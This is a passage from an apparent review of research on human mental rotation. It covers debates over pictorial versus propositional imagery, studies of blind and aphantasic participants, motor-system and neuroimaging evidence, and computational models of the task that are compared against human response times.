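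More recent work suggests that people turn much less than a full picture. Xu and Franconeri (2015), in *Capacity for Visual Features in Mental Rotation*, asked people to mentally turn a simple shape with several parts and keep track of which feature belonged to which part. People could keep only one feature attached to its part, usually the part at the top of the object, where they kept their attention. If people turn a single landmark and fill in the rest from memory, a polygon with 24 corners would be no harder to turn than one with 6, which could explain why complexity made no difference to Cooper and Podgorny's participants.

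### Can response times identify a format at all?

Anderson thought that such experiments could not settle the dispute, because of the trade-off between form and process that Gureckis also points out. For example, a description might contain the statement "the long arm points to 40°", and a process might repeatedly add 10° to this number until it reached the target. Response times would rise in a straight line with the angle, although nothing in the system resembles a picture.

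The general argument is a recipe for imitation. Suppose that one theory has people turning pictures by an operation *T*, and that every description corresponds to exactly one picture. A rival theory can then define its own operation *T\** on descriptions:

*T\**(description) = back-translation of *T*(picture translated from the description)

The rival converts the description into a picture, turns the picture and converts it back into a description, so it always arrives at the equivalent result. Anderson concluded that only physiological data could settle whether mental images are pictorial or propositional (made up of abstract statements that can be true or false), though he thought simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice somewhat.

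Pylyshyn accepted that a representation and a process can trade off, but not freely. His main objection was that translation takes time. If each translation took 10 milliseconds for a simple figure and 50 for a complex one, nine small turns would add 90 milliseconds for the simple figure and 450 for the complex one. The rival theory would then predict a steeper slope for complex figures, and the original would not. Pylyshyn added that a process invented to explain one experiment must also work in others. Physicists could likewise make correct predictions in a limited area with different notions of mass and force, but their theory would be less general. In a separate critique, RAND's *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Frederick Hayes-Roth argued that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions.

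Pylyshyn's reply is convincing about step-by-step imitation, but it doesn't show that a slope alone can identify a format. His experiments count against one combination, in which a closed process turns a whole image and a separate process compares it. He acknowledged that they did not test hybrid theories, in which people might turn parts of an image and also use descriptions. He doubted that such theories had a future, but the network by Khazoum and colleagues is broadly this kind of hybrid, with both a spatial and a symbolic representation.

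### Left, right and stored views

Geoffrey Hinton and Lawrence Parsons proposed in 1981 that people need to turn an object mentally to judge its handedness because their description of it leaves handedness out. On their account, which Tarr and Pinker summarise, people judge handedness by their own left and right. An upright R has its loop on the viewer's right, but when the letter is upside down, the loop is on the viewer's left. People therefore have to turn the letter upright before they can tell whether it is normal or mirrored. To recognise it as an R, they only need to notice a stem, a loop and a leg, which both versions have.

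This explains a difference between two tasks. In several experiments, people took about the same time to name a letter at any tilt, but took longer at larger tilts to say whether it was mirrored. According to Hinton and Parsons, people recognise the letter from a description and use rotation only to find its left and right.

Tarr and Pinker doubted that recognition is generally this independent of orientation. Some of the experiments used shapes that people could identify by a detail that looked the same at any angle. Tilt also had a small but persistent effect on how fast people named letters. Above all, people have seen letters at many angles and may remember what they look like at each one.

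In four experiments, Tarr and Pinker therefore taught people new shapes at a single orientation. At first, people took longer to name a shape the further it was turned from that orientation, and the time rose at about the same rate as in classic rotation experiments. After much practice at a few other orientations, people were almost equally fast at all of them. Tarr and Pinker then showed the shapes at new orientations, and response times rose with the distance from the nearest practised one. If people had been using a description that ignores orientation, they would have been just as fast at the new orientations. They seem instead to have stored several views and mentally turned each new view to match one they knew.

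When people had to name mirrored versions of the shapes, they took the same time at every tilt. Tarr and Pinker suggest that people flipped the shape over in depth. Whatever the tilt of a flat mirror image, a 180° turn about the right axis lines it up with the original. If the tilt is 60°, the axis lies 30° from the vertical. The turn is the same size at every tilt, so it always takes the same time. The flip would not help anyone decide whether a shape is mirrored, because it removes the difference between the mirror image and the original. But if the explanation is right, people can rotate even a flat shape through the third dimension, which a process limited to moving points around a picture could not do.

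### Comparing views by how far the parts move

The strongest recent evidence that people rotate pictures comes from a task that didn't time their responses. In *Mental object rotation based on two-dimensional visual representations*, Stewart, Hartmann and colleagues (2022) showed 39 people pairs of views of block objects like Shepard and Metzler's. People turned one of the objects in one pair until its two views seemed as far apart as those in a standard pair. The angles they set varied greatly and systematically with the object and the viewpoint. If they had judged by angle in three dimensions, they would have set the same angle each time.

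A simple model by Stewart and colleagues predicted the pattern. It measures how far each visible point of an object would move across the picture as the object turned from one view to the other, then averages the distances. With the pole, this average would be much larger for the first 20° than for the last 20°. The model matched people's judgements far better than chance, even though the researchers had not adjusted it to the human data. Adding movement in depth made its predictions slightly worse.

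Stewart and colleagues conclude that people simulate how the flat image on the retina would change, and do not compare objects in three dimensions. This conclusion goes beyond their experiment, which measured how different two views look but did not require people to reject mirror images or measure response times. If rotation time depended on movement across the picture, turns in depth should be clearly quicker than turns in the picture plane, because part of the movement in depth is towards or away from the viewer and doesn't appear in the picture. In the 1971 experiment, turns in depth were at most slightly quicker.

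The model also requires the object's three-dimensional shape to calculate where each point would go. The follow-up, *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special* (Stewart, Fleming and Schütz, 2024), makes this explicit and suggests that people may estimate the 3D structure perfectly well and still compare views by the change in the flat image. A 3D model and a picture would then be used at different stages of the same process.

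### Rotation without sight or visual imagery

People blind from birth can do mental rotation by touch. Garbis reports that in 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback gave people pairs of Plexiglas shapes to feel. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the shapes, both for people blind from birth and for those who had lost their sight later. People blind from early on were right 91% of the time, and the others 96%. Patricia Carpenter and Philip Eisenberg found the same linear rise in 1978, when people blind from birth felt tilted letters and judged whether they were mirrored.

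Garbis tried to extend this to solid wooden blocks. Eight blind adults answered 79% of trials correctly, and their response times implied a rotation speed of about 123° per second. But when Garbis left out the wrong answers, the effect of angle was no longer statistically significant. With 32 trials per person, the experiment was too small to be strong evidence against the earlier ones.

The results from blind people show that mental rotation doesn't require a visual image with brightness, colour and perspective. They are compatible with people rotating a spatial model that they can build from touch as well as sight. Sighted people may still use visual images.

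People with aphantasia provide a closer comparison, because they can see but report that they cannot form visual images at will. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, puts them at 1–4% of the population. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire on the vividness of their imagery, scored from 16 (no imagery at all) to 80.

*Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery* (Pounder, Jacob and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia to 20 with typical imagery. The groups were equally accurate on Shepard-Metzler objects, and both took longer at larger angles. Only the 17 people with the lowest possible imagery score were reliably slower than the comparison group. The task was easier than the original in one respect, because about half of the non-matching pairs were different objects rather than mirror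 images, and people could have rejected some of these without mentally rotating them.

A larger study, *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and Pearson, 2024), tested people on block objects and on a human figure in various orientations. In both tasks, people with aphantasia were slower but made fewer errors, and in both groups times and errors rose linearly with the angle. *Neural correlates of mental rotation in aphantasia*, which Paul, Roberts and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026, found no difference in speed at any angle. Accuracy differed only at 150°, where people with aphantasia did worse. The results differ on which group is faster or more accurate, but in all of the studies people without visual imagery could do the task.

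Phillips explains this by separating two kinds of imagery. Visual-object imagery represents what things look like, including their colour and brightness, while spatial imagery represents where their parts are. Phillips argues that many people with aphantasia lack only the visual-object kind. Their pupils don't respond when they try to imagine something bright, which suggests that they aren't just describing ordinary imagery differently. Brain injuries can also impair one kind and spare the other. Martha Farah and colleagues described a patient who performed normally on mental rotation but very badly on questions about colours and animals' tails, and other patients have shown the opposite pattern.

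Kay and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the strategies participants reported. Most of those with typical imagery said they imagined the object or themselves turning, while those with aphantasia favoured analytic strategies, such as checking the parts against logical criteria. These reports may be wrong, but if they are right, response times can rise in a straight line with the angle even when people don't mentally rotate anything, and the main evidence for mental rotation since 1971 is weaker than it seems.

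One man's results suggest that both explanations can hold for the same person. M. X., an architect, lost his visual imagery after a heart procedure. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that he was as accurate as other people on Shepard-Metzler objects, but his response times barely changed between rotations of 40° and 160°. He said he compared the angles between the parts by eye.

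Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*, later showed M. X. tilted letters that vanished after half a second, so he could not compare anything by eye. This time his response times rose with the angle, as other people's did. Electrodes on his scalp also recorded a signal that usually grows with the size of a mental rotation. The signal changed with the angle in this way for normal letters but not for mirrored ones, although he still judged the mirrored letters accurately. He apparently rotated something in his mind, without picturing it, when he had to, and used another method when the objects stayed in view.

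## Are the brain's movement systems part of mental rotation?

If some people can rotate an object mentally without picturing it, mental rotation may not depend on vision alone. In *Motor Processes in Mental Rotation*, Wexler, Kosslyn and Berthoz (1997) proposed that people doing mental rotation plan, but don't make, the hand movement that would turn the object, and predict what they would see if they made it. In Hamrick's terms, the planned movement would be the action, and the prediction of its visual result would be the transition function.

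### Where activity rises with the angle

Zacks (2008), in *Neuroimaging studies of mental rotation*, combined the results of 32 brain-imaging papers on mental rotation. Together, the papers reported activity in every lobe of the brain, perhaps partly because their comparisons varied so much. Some compared mental rotation with staring at a cross, so their results also included activity from looking at the shapes and pressing a button. Zacks therefore separately analysed comparisons within a single task, such as large rotations against small ones, where the looking and pressing stay the same.

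In these stricter comparisons, the most consistent activity was in and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the upper back part of the brain. In monkeys, this region contains maps of places the animal intends to look at or reach for. Several studies also found that activity there rose with rotation angle or response time. Zacks considered this relatively good support for the view that mental rotation continuously transforms an analog spatial representation.

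The scans don't show that mental rotation is continuous. Trials with larger angles take longer and, as Just and Carpenter found, involve more glances between the objects. A region that helps direct the eyes could be more active at 160° than at 20° for that reason alone, or because people repeat a quick comparison more often. Zacks grants that the location of activity is weak evidence of what a region does, and that the increase in activity with angle doesn't show whether people rotate whole objects or parts of them.

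The stricter comparisons also showed activity in what is probably the supplementary motor area, a frontal region that responds when people imagine moving. The primary motor cortex, which has denser connections to the spinal cord, was active mainly in the looser ones, so that activity probably came from pressing the button.

How much the motor regions contribute seems to depend on how people approach the task. Zacks describes an experiment by Kosslyn and colleagues in which people rotated abstract figures after training to imagine either an outside force or their own right hand turning the object. Activity in a motor region was higher when they imagined using their hand. In another experiment, people showed more motor activity while rotating abstract objects if they had first rotated pictures of hands than if they had rotated only abstract objects.

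More motor activity can accompany worse performance. Bersier, Rumiati and Ionta (2025), in *Stimulus-specific influence of gender on mental-rotation-related brain activity*, scanned 57 people as they mentally rotated block figures, human bodies and everyday objects. Among the women, those with more activity in motor and premotor areas were less accurate. This correlation could mean that imagining a hand movement is a poor strategy, or that people fall back on it when they find the task hard.

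Averaging over many people may also hide differences in how they do the task. Uslu, Tangermann and Vögele (2024), in *Estimating person-specific neural correlates of mental rotation*, trained a separate statistical model for each person to predict their response times from electrical activity at the scalp. The predictions were slightly better than guessing the person's average response time, but were less accurate when the researchers applied one person's model to someone else.

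### A direction that turns in a monkey's motor cortex

Scans are too slow and coarse to follow the intermediate states that Cooper inferred from response times. In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector*, Georgopoulos, Lurito and colleagues (1989) looked for such states by recording from individual cells in the motor cortex of a rhesus monkey. The direction of a light varied from trial to trial, and the monkey had to move its arm in the direction 90° anticlockwise from the light. If the light was on the right, for example, the correct movement was straight ahead.

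Many cells in the motor cortex have a preferred direction, for which they fire most. The University of Minnesota's *Cognition* (2000) explains how researchers combine them into a population vector, a weighted sum of the cells' contributions. In simplified form:

population vector = sum over all cells of (activity of the cell × its preferred direction)

If a cell that prefers "right" and a cell that prefers "ahead" are equally active and the others are silent, the population vector points diagonally between those two directions.

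Before the monkey moved, the population vector pointed towards the light, then turned gradually anticlockwise until it pointed where the arm was about to go. It turned at an average of 732° per second, so a 90° turn takes about an eighth of a second. Georgopoulos and colleagues called this direct neural evidence for mental rotation.

However, the population vector can turn even if none of the signals it sums do. Suppose that one group of cells represents the direction of the light and another the direction of the movement, 90° away, and that the first signal fades while the second grows. When their strengths are 0.75 and 0.25, the sum points 18° away from the light. At equal strengths it points 45° away, and at 0.25 and 0.75 it points 72° away. The vector sweeps through the whole angle, although the brain represents only two fixed directions. Activity in cells that prefer the directions in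 between would not rule out this explanation, because computer simulations of two fixed signals produce that activity too.

The monkey's task also differs from comparing objects. A direction in a plane is a single angle, and the monkey always had to add the same 90° to it. It did not have to find the axis or size of the turn, keep the parts of a shape together, or tell an object from its mirror image. The monkey also had to move in the rotated direction, so the population vector had to end up pointing that way whatever process produced the movement. Someone who compares two Shepard-Metzler objects only has to press a button or pull a lever, and the direction of that movement is unrelated to the imagined turn.

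Wexler and colleagues cite a better reason to connect the two tasks. When people must move at an angle from a stimulus, they take longer to start if the angle is larger. People who are fast at this also tend to be fast at rotating visual images, and neither speed is related to their speed on a memory task. This suggests that the two kinds of rotation share some limit, though it could lie outside the motor cortex.

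### Turning a handle while turning an image

If imagining a turn and making one use the same process, people who do both at once should do better when the directions agree. Wexler and colleagues tested this with 12 volunteers. A small flat figure appeared at the top of a screen and vanished, and an arrow showed where it would reappear and at what angle. After 1.5 seconds, either the same figure or its mirror image appeared, and the volunteer used a foot switch to indicate which it was. From the moment the figure vanished, the volunteer also moved a joystick in a circle at a practised speed, looking through a tunnel that hid the hand.

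In the first session, people answered in 1.68 seconds on average when the hand and the image had to turn the same way, and in 2.13 seconds when they had to turn in opposite ways. Hand speed also mattered. Half the group moved the joystick at 45° per second in the first session and 90° in the second, and became much faster at mental rotation. The other half used the speeds in the opposite order and became slightly slower, despite the practice.

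In the first session, people who turned the joystick slowly, at 45° per second, responded fastest when the figure reappeared rotated 45° in the direction of their hand, rather than upright. Their hand had turned 67.5° by the time the figure reappeared. In the group that turned the joystick at 90° per second, the hand had turned 135°, and matching directions helped most at large angles. Turning the hand seems to have rotated the mental image too. Wexler and colleagues argue that simply confusing "clockwise" with "anticlockwise" in memory could not explain such detailed effects.

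The experiment has some weaknesses. Wexler and colleagues calculated the speed of mental rotation by dividing the angle by the whole response time. That time includes deciding and responding but leaves out the 1.5-second head start. The figure also moved around the screen as it turned, so the circling hand may have drawn attention towards one side.

In the second session, the effect of direction almost vanished, with averages of 1.60 and 1.65 seconds for the two directions. Some volunteers said they had switched from mental rotation to using landmarks or memory. Moving the joystick had also become easier and may have needed less planning. Frick (2009), in *Motor Processes in Children's Mental Rotation*, found an effect of direction in children aged 5 and 8 but not in 11-year-olds or adults, so people may learn to keep mental rotation separate from turning something by hand.

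Wohlschläger and Wohlschläger (1998), in *Mental and manual rotation*, found that a hand movement helped or hindered mental rotation only if the hand turned about the same axis as the imagined object. In a 2001 experiment by Andreas Wohlschläger, an arrow showed people which way to turn a knob later, and they judged a block figure before turning it. They answered about 230 milliseconds faster when the planned turn and the mental turn had the same direction, and the difference grew with the angle. Janczyk and colleagues (2012), in *Effective rotations*, cite this result as evidence that planning a movement is enough to affect mental rotation.

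Everyone in that experiment had twisted their hand in advance to remember the direction, so the feeling of the twisted hand could have caused the effect. Wohlschläger therefore had another group hold down two buttons to keep the hand still, and the effect remained. A further group twisted their hand without planning to turn anything and showed no reliable effect.

A plan to turn a knob includes both a command to the muscles and an expectation of what will happen. Janczyk and colleagues separated the two by making a turn of the hand produce a visible rotation in either the same or the opposite direction. Mental rotation made it easier to produce a visible rotation in the same direction as the mental one, whichever way the hand had to turn. *In touch with mental rotation* describes a similar effect without a hand movement. People judged rotated letters more easily when something turned on their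 palm in the same direction as the mental rotation. Imagined and real turns may therefore share a general sense of direction that sight, touch and action all use. If so, Wexler and colleagues could still be right that people predict what an action would look like, but mental rotation would not need a command to the muscles.

The effect of direction also varies with the object. In *Object- and direction-specific interference between manual and mental rotation*, Sack, Lindner and Linden (2007) had people turn a wheel during the task. Turning it in either direction slowed mental rotation of block figures, compared with keeping the hand still. Mental rotation of pictured hands slowed only when people turned the wheel in the opposite direction to the mental rotation. With block figures, turning the wheel may just have distracted people.

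### Disrupting the motor cortex

Interference between two tasks suggests that they share a process, but doesn't show where in the brain it happens. Brain stimulation can show whether a particular region matters. Zacks cites three studies in which researchers briefly disrupted the left motor cortex with magnetic pulses. This impaired the mental rotation of hands, but not of letters or feet. If all mental rotation depended on the motor cortex, rotating letters should have become harder too. The pulses were not precise enough to show which of several neighbouring motor areas was responsible.

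Doganci, Iannotti and colleagues (2023), in *How embodied is cognition?*, found the same division between hands and letters without using brain stimulation. They scanned 30 people pressing buttons with either a finger they chose or one that a cue specified. The extra brain activity when people chose served as a measure of motor planning. On another day, 24 of them judged rotated hands and letters, answering aloud so that they did not have to plan a hand movement. Planning activity in parietal and premotor regions predicted how much a person slowed down for upside-down hands, but not for upside-down letters.

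Doganci and colleagues designed the study this way because two tasks can activate the same region for different reasons. If a measure from one task predicts performance in another, that is better evidence of a shared process than overlapping activity. Such a prediction is still a correlation, and a sample of 24 people could easily miss a weak link with letters.

De Sandi, Ruggiero and colleagues (2026) found that stimulating the cerebellum, which helps control movement, had little effect on mental rotation (*Exploring the effects of cerebellar tDCS on mental rotation*). They passed a weak current over the cerebellum of 28 people for 20 minutes and gave 27 others a sham treatment. The average response time for abstract shapes fell from 3.08 to 2.57 seconds, with no reliable overall difference between the groups. The current made a difference only on match trials at 0°, which require no rotation.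 The researchers chose a sample size to detect a large effect, so the cerebellum may still make a small contribution. They also cite earlier studies in which stimulating prefrontal and parietal areas made people faster at mentally rotating hands.

### A hidden object in a turning room

The visual cortex can keep track of an object's orientation while the object is out of sight. In the first of two experiments in *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex* (Aldegheri, Gayet and Peelen, 2026), 35 people saw a room containing a bed or couch. The room turned in steps, by 30° or 90° in total. After two steps something hid the object, and people could not know how much further the room would turn. The object then reappeared, usually at the angle that matched the room's rotation, and people judged a slight change in its orientation. They were right 64% of the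 time when the angle matched and 60% when it did not.

Depending on its final angle, the object looked either wide, like a bed from the side, or narrow, like a bed from the end. Aldegheri and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two views apart using activity in the visual cortex. In early visual areas, the classifier was more accurate when the object fitted the room. In the second experiment, they applied the method while the object was still hidden. Activity in later visual areas showed whether the object would now look wide or narrow, so the brain had apparently updated its representation of the hidden object to match the room.

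The experiment shows that the brain can produce the result of a turn, but not how it does so. The classifier distinguished only two shapes, so it could not show whether the brain's representation of the hidden bed passed through the orientations in between. The visible room also showed people how far to turn the object, whereas in Shepard and Metzler's task they have to work this out themselves.

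### What a modeller can take from the brain

Based on these studies, the parietal cortex is a plausible site for the rotation, and visual areas can hold the result. A model of how people judge block figures or letters does not need a simulated hand, although a model of how they judge pictures of hands probably does.

The evidence also suggests that activity should increase with the angle of rotation, but a smooth turn, a series of small steps and a growing number of quick jumps would all fit that pattern. Even the monkey's population vector, the closest thing to a recording of a turn in progress, is compatible with a gradual switch between two fixed directions.

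Zacks comes closest to proposing a mechanism. An object has its own top, front and sides, and people also locate it relative to the surroundings. In Zacks's account, mental rotation updates the relation between these two frames of reference, and a person who imagines holding the object can use the hand as a third. Zacks suggests that groups of parietal cells align the frames, perhaps through associations learned from a lifetime of watching things turn. But the account doesn't specify how the cells calculate where each part of the object should go, or how they determine the angle. A working model needs those steps, and Khazoum and colleagues propose a cortical circuit that could shift activity in the required way.

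## How did earlier computer models reproduce the response times?

A computer program for mental rotation needs the steps that Zacks's account leaves out. Researchers have written such programs since the 1970s, and most take longer for larger angles, as people do.

A program can rotate an object by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix, which takes as long for 20° as for 180°. To make response times rise with the angle, a programmer has to make the program turn the object in steps, and a good model also needs a reason why the steps are necessary.

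### A picture on a grid

In *A Simulation of Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn and Shwartz (1977) turned the idea of depictive images into a program. Davies (2006), who summarised the paper, believes it was the first implemented theory of mental imagery. The program generated an image of an object from information in its memory about what the object looks like and facts about it.

In *Continuous Processing with Symbolic Memory Representations*, Levin (1981) describes the image as a grid of cells, each with its own brightness. To rotate it, the program moved the contents of each cell to another cell, one step at a time. But a grid doesn't require small steps, because a cell's contents can move to the far side as easily as to the next cell. Kosslyn and Shwartz used large steps "to save time", and Levin asks why people don't do the same. The grid allows gradual rotation but does not explain it, so the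 model needs an extra rule limiting step size to reproduce the rise in response times.

As Anderson's argument implies, the same rule would work without a picture. Levin describes a letter P by the compass directions between its parts, and each quarter turn clockwise replaces "north" with "east", "east" with "south" and so on.

Levin presents this only to reject it, because it jumps 90° at a time. In the theory he prefers, each compass direction can be more or less active, and a part halfway between north and east activates both equally. During rotation, one direction fades as the next becomes more active, much like the gradual switch that might explain the monkey's population vector. Because active concepts influence one another, their activity takes time to settle, and Levin argues that this limits the speed of rotation.

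The grid program also could not do Shepard and Metzler's task. Hamrick and Griffiths (2014) point out in *What to simulate?* that it modelled the image but not how a person decides which images to generate. It therefore had no rule for deciding which way to rotate the image or when to stop.

### Passing a shape from neighbour to neighbour

*A Parallel-Process Model of Mental Rotation* (Funt, 1983) gives a reason for the small steps. Funt's program simulates 482 simple processors, spread evenly over an imaginary sphere with the object at its centre. Each processor covers a narrow cone that reaches to the centre, and stores the distances at which the object's surface crosses that cone. Together the processors hold a complete 3D model of the object, including its back.

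All the processors work at the same time, but each can pass its part of the shape only to the five or six processors next to it, because connecting every processor to every other would take 115,921 links, while connecting only neighbours takes 1,440. To rotate the object, each processor adds the same small angle to the position of its part. If the part now lies outside the processor's own cone, the processor passes it to a neighbour. No part can skip over a processor, so a turn of 120° takes twice as many steps as a turn of 60°. This applies equally to turns in depth and in the picture plane.

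The program receives the endpoints of the lines in two drawings of Shepard-Metzler objects. A separate routine recovers the 3D shapes, using the fact that every face is a square of the same size. Funt does not offer this routine as a model of human vision.

The program first calculates each object's principal axes. In a long object, one of these runs roughly along its length. The program compares the two objects' axes to find the axis, direction and angle of the turn, then makes the whole turn before comparing the shapes once. In the three tests Funt reports, two matching pairs, initially 27° and 84° apart, agreed at 92% or more of the processors after the turn, while a pair of different objects agreed at 27%.

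The wiring explains the slope better than a rule about step size does, but the principal axes make the rotation almost unnecessary. To tell the two ends of each axis apart, the program measures how lopsided the object is along that axis, and it uses only sets of axes with the same handedness. The product of the three measurements has the same sign for an object in every orientation and the opposite sign for its mirror image, unless one of the measurements is zero. The program could therefore recognise most mirror images before rotating anything.

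Funt also lists ways in which the program differs from people. It should rotate large and small shapes equally fast, whereas Shwartz had found that people turn large polygons more slowly. It also cannot slide an object sideways. But a complex shape slows the program very little, which fits Cooper and Podgorny's finding with polygons of 6 to 24 corners.

### If–then rules and differences between people

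In *Cognitive Coordinate Systems*, Just and Carpenter (1984) wanted to explain why some people are much faster than others. They used the Cube Comparisons test, which shows two drawings of toy blocks with a different letter or number on every face. Each drawing shows three faces, and people decide whether both drawings could show the same block.

Their simulation consists of if–then rules that act on a list of facts. A fact might be that the letter B is on the top face of the right-hand cube, turned by 90°. The program receives these facts ready-made, with positions and orientations stored as numbers. It then proceeds as follows:

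1. It finds a letter that appears on both cubes.
2. It calculates an axis and the shorter direction of turn.
3. It turns the letter on the right-hand cube by one small step per cycle, and checks after each step whether the letter lines up with its twin.
4. When the letters line up, it repeats the same turns on the other letters. If they all end up where they should, the cubes match.

Just and Carpenter wrote one version of their model to simulate students who scored low on spatial ability tests and another to simulate students who scored high. A cycle lasts about 0.2 seconds in both, but the low-ability version turns a letter by 15° per cycle and the high-ability version by 30°. The low-ability version can also turn a cube only about axes that run straight through its faces. The high-ability version can use any axis, so it can sometimes replace two quarter turns with a single 120° turn about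 a corner. One problem of this kind takes the low-ability version 48 cycles, or about 9.9 seconds, and the high-ability version 23 cycles, or about 4.8 seconds.

The number of cycles accounted for 94.2% of the variance among 12 average response times, one for each combination of two student groups and six problem types. Just and Carpenter had estimated the step sizes and the length of a cycle from the same data, which makes the close fit less impressive. They also acknowledge that high scorers might take faster steps instead of larger ones. Steps of 30° every 0.2 seconds and steps of 15° every 0.1 seconds both equal 150° per second, so the slope is the same.

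The simulation and Funt's program both predict times that rise with the angle, but only the simulation fits the students' eye movements. When two pairs of letters matched, the students looked at the second pair for about as long as the first. We would expect this if people turn one face at a time, as the simulation does. Funt's program turns the whole object at once, so the second pair should take hardly any extra time.

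Low scorers made 71% of their errors on two types of problem in which a letter may have to pass through a hidden face before reaching a visible one. They said they had lost track of the letter. Just and Carpenter suggest that the program could make the same mistake if its record of a letter faded while the letter was out of sight.

One of the high scorers compared relations between letters instead of rotating anything. For example, he checked which side of the L the bottom of the P pointed to. He took between 8 and 10 seconds on every problem that called for a rotation, and the size of the rotation had little effect on his time. Just and Carpenter left him out of the simulation, so it models only people who solve the task by rotating.

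### Which way to turn

Both programs calculate the turn before making it. According to Hamrick and Griffiths, this assumes that people can easily tell which points on the two objects correspond. The criticism applies more to the lettered cubes, where the letters label the parts, than to principal axes, which don't depend on matching points. But if people can't calculate the turn in advance, they have to search for it. Anderson had dismissed the choice of direction as a "technical difficulty", but it can determine whether a model produces a slope at all.

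Suppose a program turns an object in the picture plane by 20° at a time. Each step takes a third of a second, and everything else takes 1 second. After each step, the program scores the match between the two objects:

match = 1 − remaining angle ÷ 180°

The program stops when the score passes 0.95, which means the objects are less than 9° apart. For a pair 60° apart, the score starts at 0.67 and rises to 0.78, 0.89 and 1, so the program stops after three steps, or 2 seconds in total. Pairs 120° and 180° apart take six and nine steps, so the times match those of smooth rotation at 60° per second.

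If the program starts in the wrong direction and keeps going, it has to turn the 60° pair through 300°, which takes 15 steps and 6 seconds. If it instead reverses as soon as a step makes the match worse, it wastes one step going the wrong way and another coming back, or two thirds of a second in all. For a 180° pair, the rotation is the same length in either direction.

| Angular disparity | Right direction | Wrong direction, then reverses | Wrong direction throughout |
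|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2 s | 2.67 s | 6 s |
| 120° | 3 s | 3.67 s | 5 s |
| 180° | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |

A program that picks its direction at random and never reverses would average 4 seconds at all three angles from 60° to 180°, even though it rotates the object at a steady speed on every trial. If the program could reverse, its averages would be 2.33, 3.33 and 4 seconds, which rise with the angle but level off slightly towards 180°.

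Even the program that can reverse has trouble in other cases. With steps of 50°, it would stop 10° short of the target on a 60° pair, score the match just under 0.95 and continue past the target. It would rotate the object through more than four full turns before landing within the limit. On mirror trials the match would never be good enough, so the program would need a rule for when to stop. Trying a full circle in steps of 20° would take 7 seconds, compared with the 3.8 seconds that people averaged in 1971. The example also assumes that the match improves steadily as the objects come into line. With real shapes, it may improve and then worsen before the true alignment.

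Hamrick and Griffiths compared four strategies on flat, random shapes with five or six corners. Their programs received the coordinates of the corners. Only the first strategy also received information about which corners corresponded:

- The oracle calculates the correct turn in advance and makes it in small steps.
- The threshold strategy starts in a random direction, reverses if the match gets worse, and stops when the match is good enough. If it finds no match, it flips the shape over and starts again.
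- Hill climbing turns the shape as long as the match improves, then stops, even if a better match exists further round.
- Bayesian quadrature does not look for a perfect match. It estimates the total similarity across all angles, once for the shape as it is and once for its mirror image. At each point it chooses the action that should reduce its uncertainty most, and it answers when it is 95% confident which total is larger.

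They then compared the number of actions each strategy took with the response times of 200 people who had judged the same shapes online. These people were right 88% of the time.

| Strategy | Correlation with human response times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.56 | 100% |
| Threshold | 0.38 | 100% |
| Hill climbing | 0.09 | 60% |
| Bayesian quadrature | 0.26 to 0.31 | 95% |

The oracle predicts response times best, but only because it receives the information that makes the search unnecessary. It also never makes a mistake, whereas people made more mistakes at larger angles. The threshold strategy also fails to reproduce this pattern of errors. When Hamrick and Griffiths adjusted its step size to fit human times, the strategy sometimes jumped past the match and had to go round again, as in the example with 50° steps.

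Bayesian quadrature does make mistakes, and the overall distribution of its response times has a similar shape to the human one. It could also explain why mirror trials are slow. If the model starts with a 55% probability that the shapes match, instead of 50%, it needs more evidence to conclude that they don't. Hamrick and Griffiths therefore consider it the most promising of the four models. The case for it is not strong, since its times fit people's less well than the oracle's do, and its accuracy on individual pairs correlated with people's at only 0.15 to 0.23. But comparing response times alone would favor the oracle, which leaves out the problem Hamrick and Griffiths set out to study.

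### Rotating a simplified shape

People may also save effort by rotating less of the object. *Modeling Spatial Abstraction during Mental Rotation* (Lovett and Schultheis, 2014) uses this idea to explain why complex shapes slow people down in some experiments but not in others. In a 1987 study by Folk and Luce, people rotated ten-sided shapes more slowly than six-sided ones only when the wrong answers closely resembled the right one.

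The model receives the outline of a flat shape and cuts it into two or three parts at its narrow points. It describes each part by its location, orientation, size and ratio of length to width. It can simplify this description by using fewer parts or dropping some measurements. It then rotates the resulting description and checks whether the parts of the two shapes match.

When the wrong answers looked very different from the original, the model needed only the size and proportions of two parts per shape to keep errors below 5%. It needed up to three parts, and their orientation too, when the wrong answers looked similar. The six-sided shapes have only two parts, while the ten-sided ones have at least three. If people simplify shapes in the same way, a complex shape would give them more to rotate only when the wrong answers look similar, as Folk and Luce found.

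But the model does not predict a time for each angle. Every rotation was 120°, and Lovett and Schultheis wrote that angle into the program, so it needed neither a search nor a stopping rule. A more basic problem is that people's times rose with the angle even in the easy condition, where they only had to compare the size and proportions of the parts. These stay the same when a part rotates, so comparing them requires no rotation. Lovett and Schultheis speculate that people also rotated the locations of the parts, either because the instructions asked them to imagine a rotation or because the locations helped them pair up the parts.

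This does not explain how people know what to leave out. The model could easily tell the polygons in Cooper and Podgorny's experiment from their mirror images, but it needed either location or orientation to do so. The right simplification depends on the wrong answers, which people have to discover as they go along. Lovett and Schultheis tried the possible simplifications themselves and did not model how a person would choose one.

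### A robot that replays what it has seen

Researchers built the ability to rotate into these programs. McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues (2016), in *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience*, instead proposed that people learn this ability by watching things turn. They tested the idea on Darwin XIII, a robot half a metre tall with a camera in its head. A simulated network of about 20,000 spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as real neurons do, controlled the robot.

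The robot saw two wooden block objects that were mirror images of each other, each in four orientations 90° apart in the picture plane. Its network first learned a separate pattern of activity for each of the eight views. The robot then learned to touch a panel when two identical views appeared one after the other. At this stage it treated a rotated object as a different object. Finally, the robot watched each object go anticlockwise through its four orientations five times. This strengthened the connections between successive patterns, so that each pattern could set off the next.

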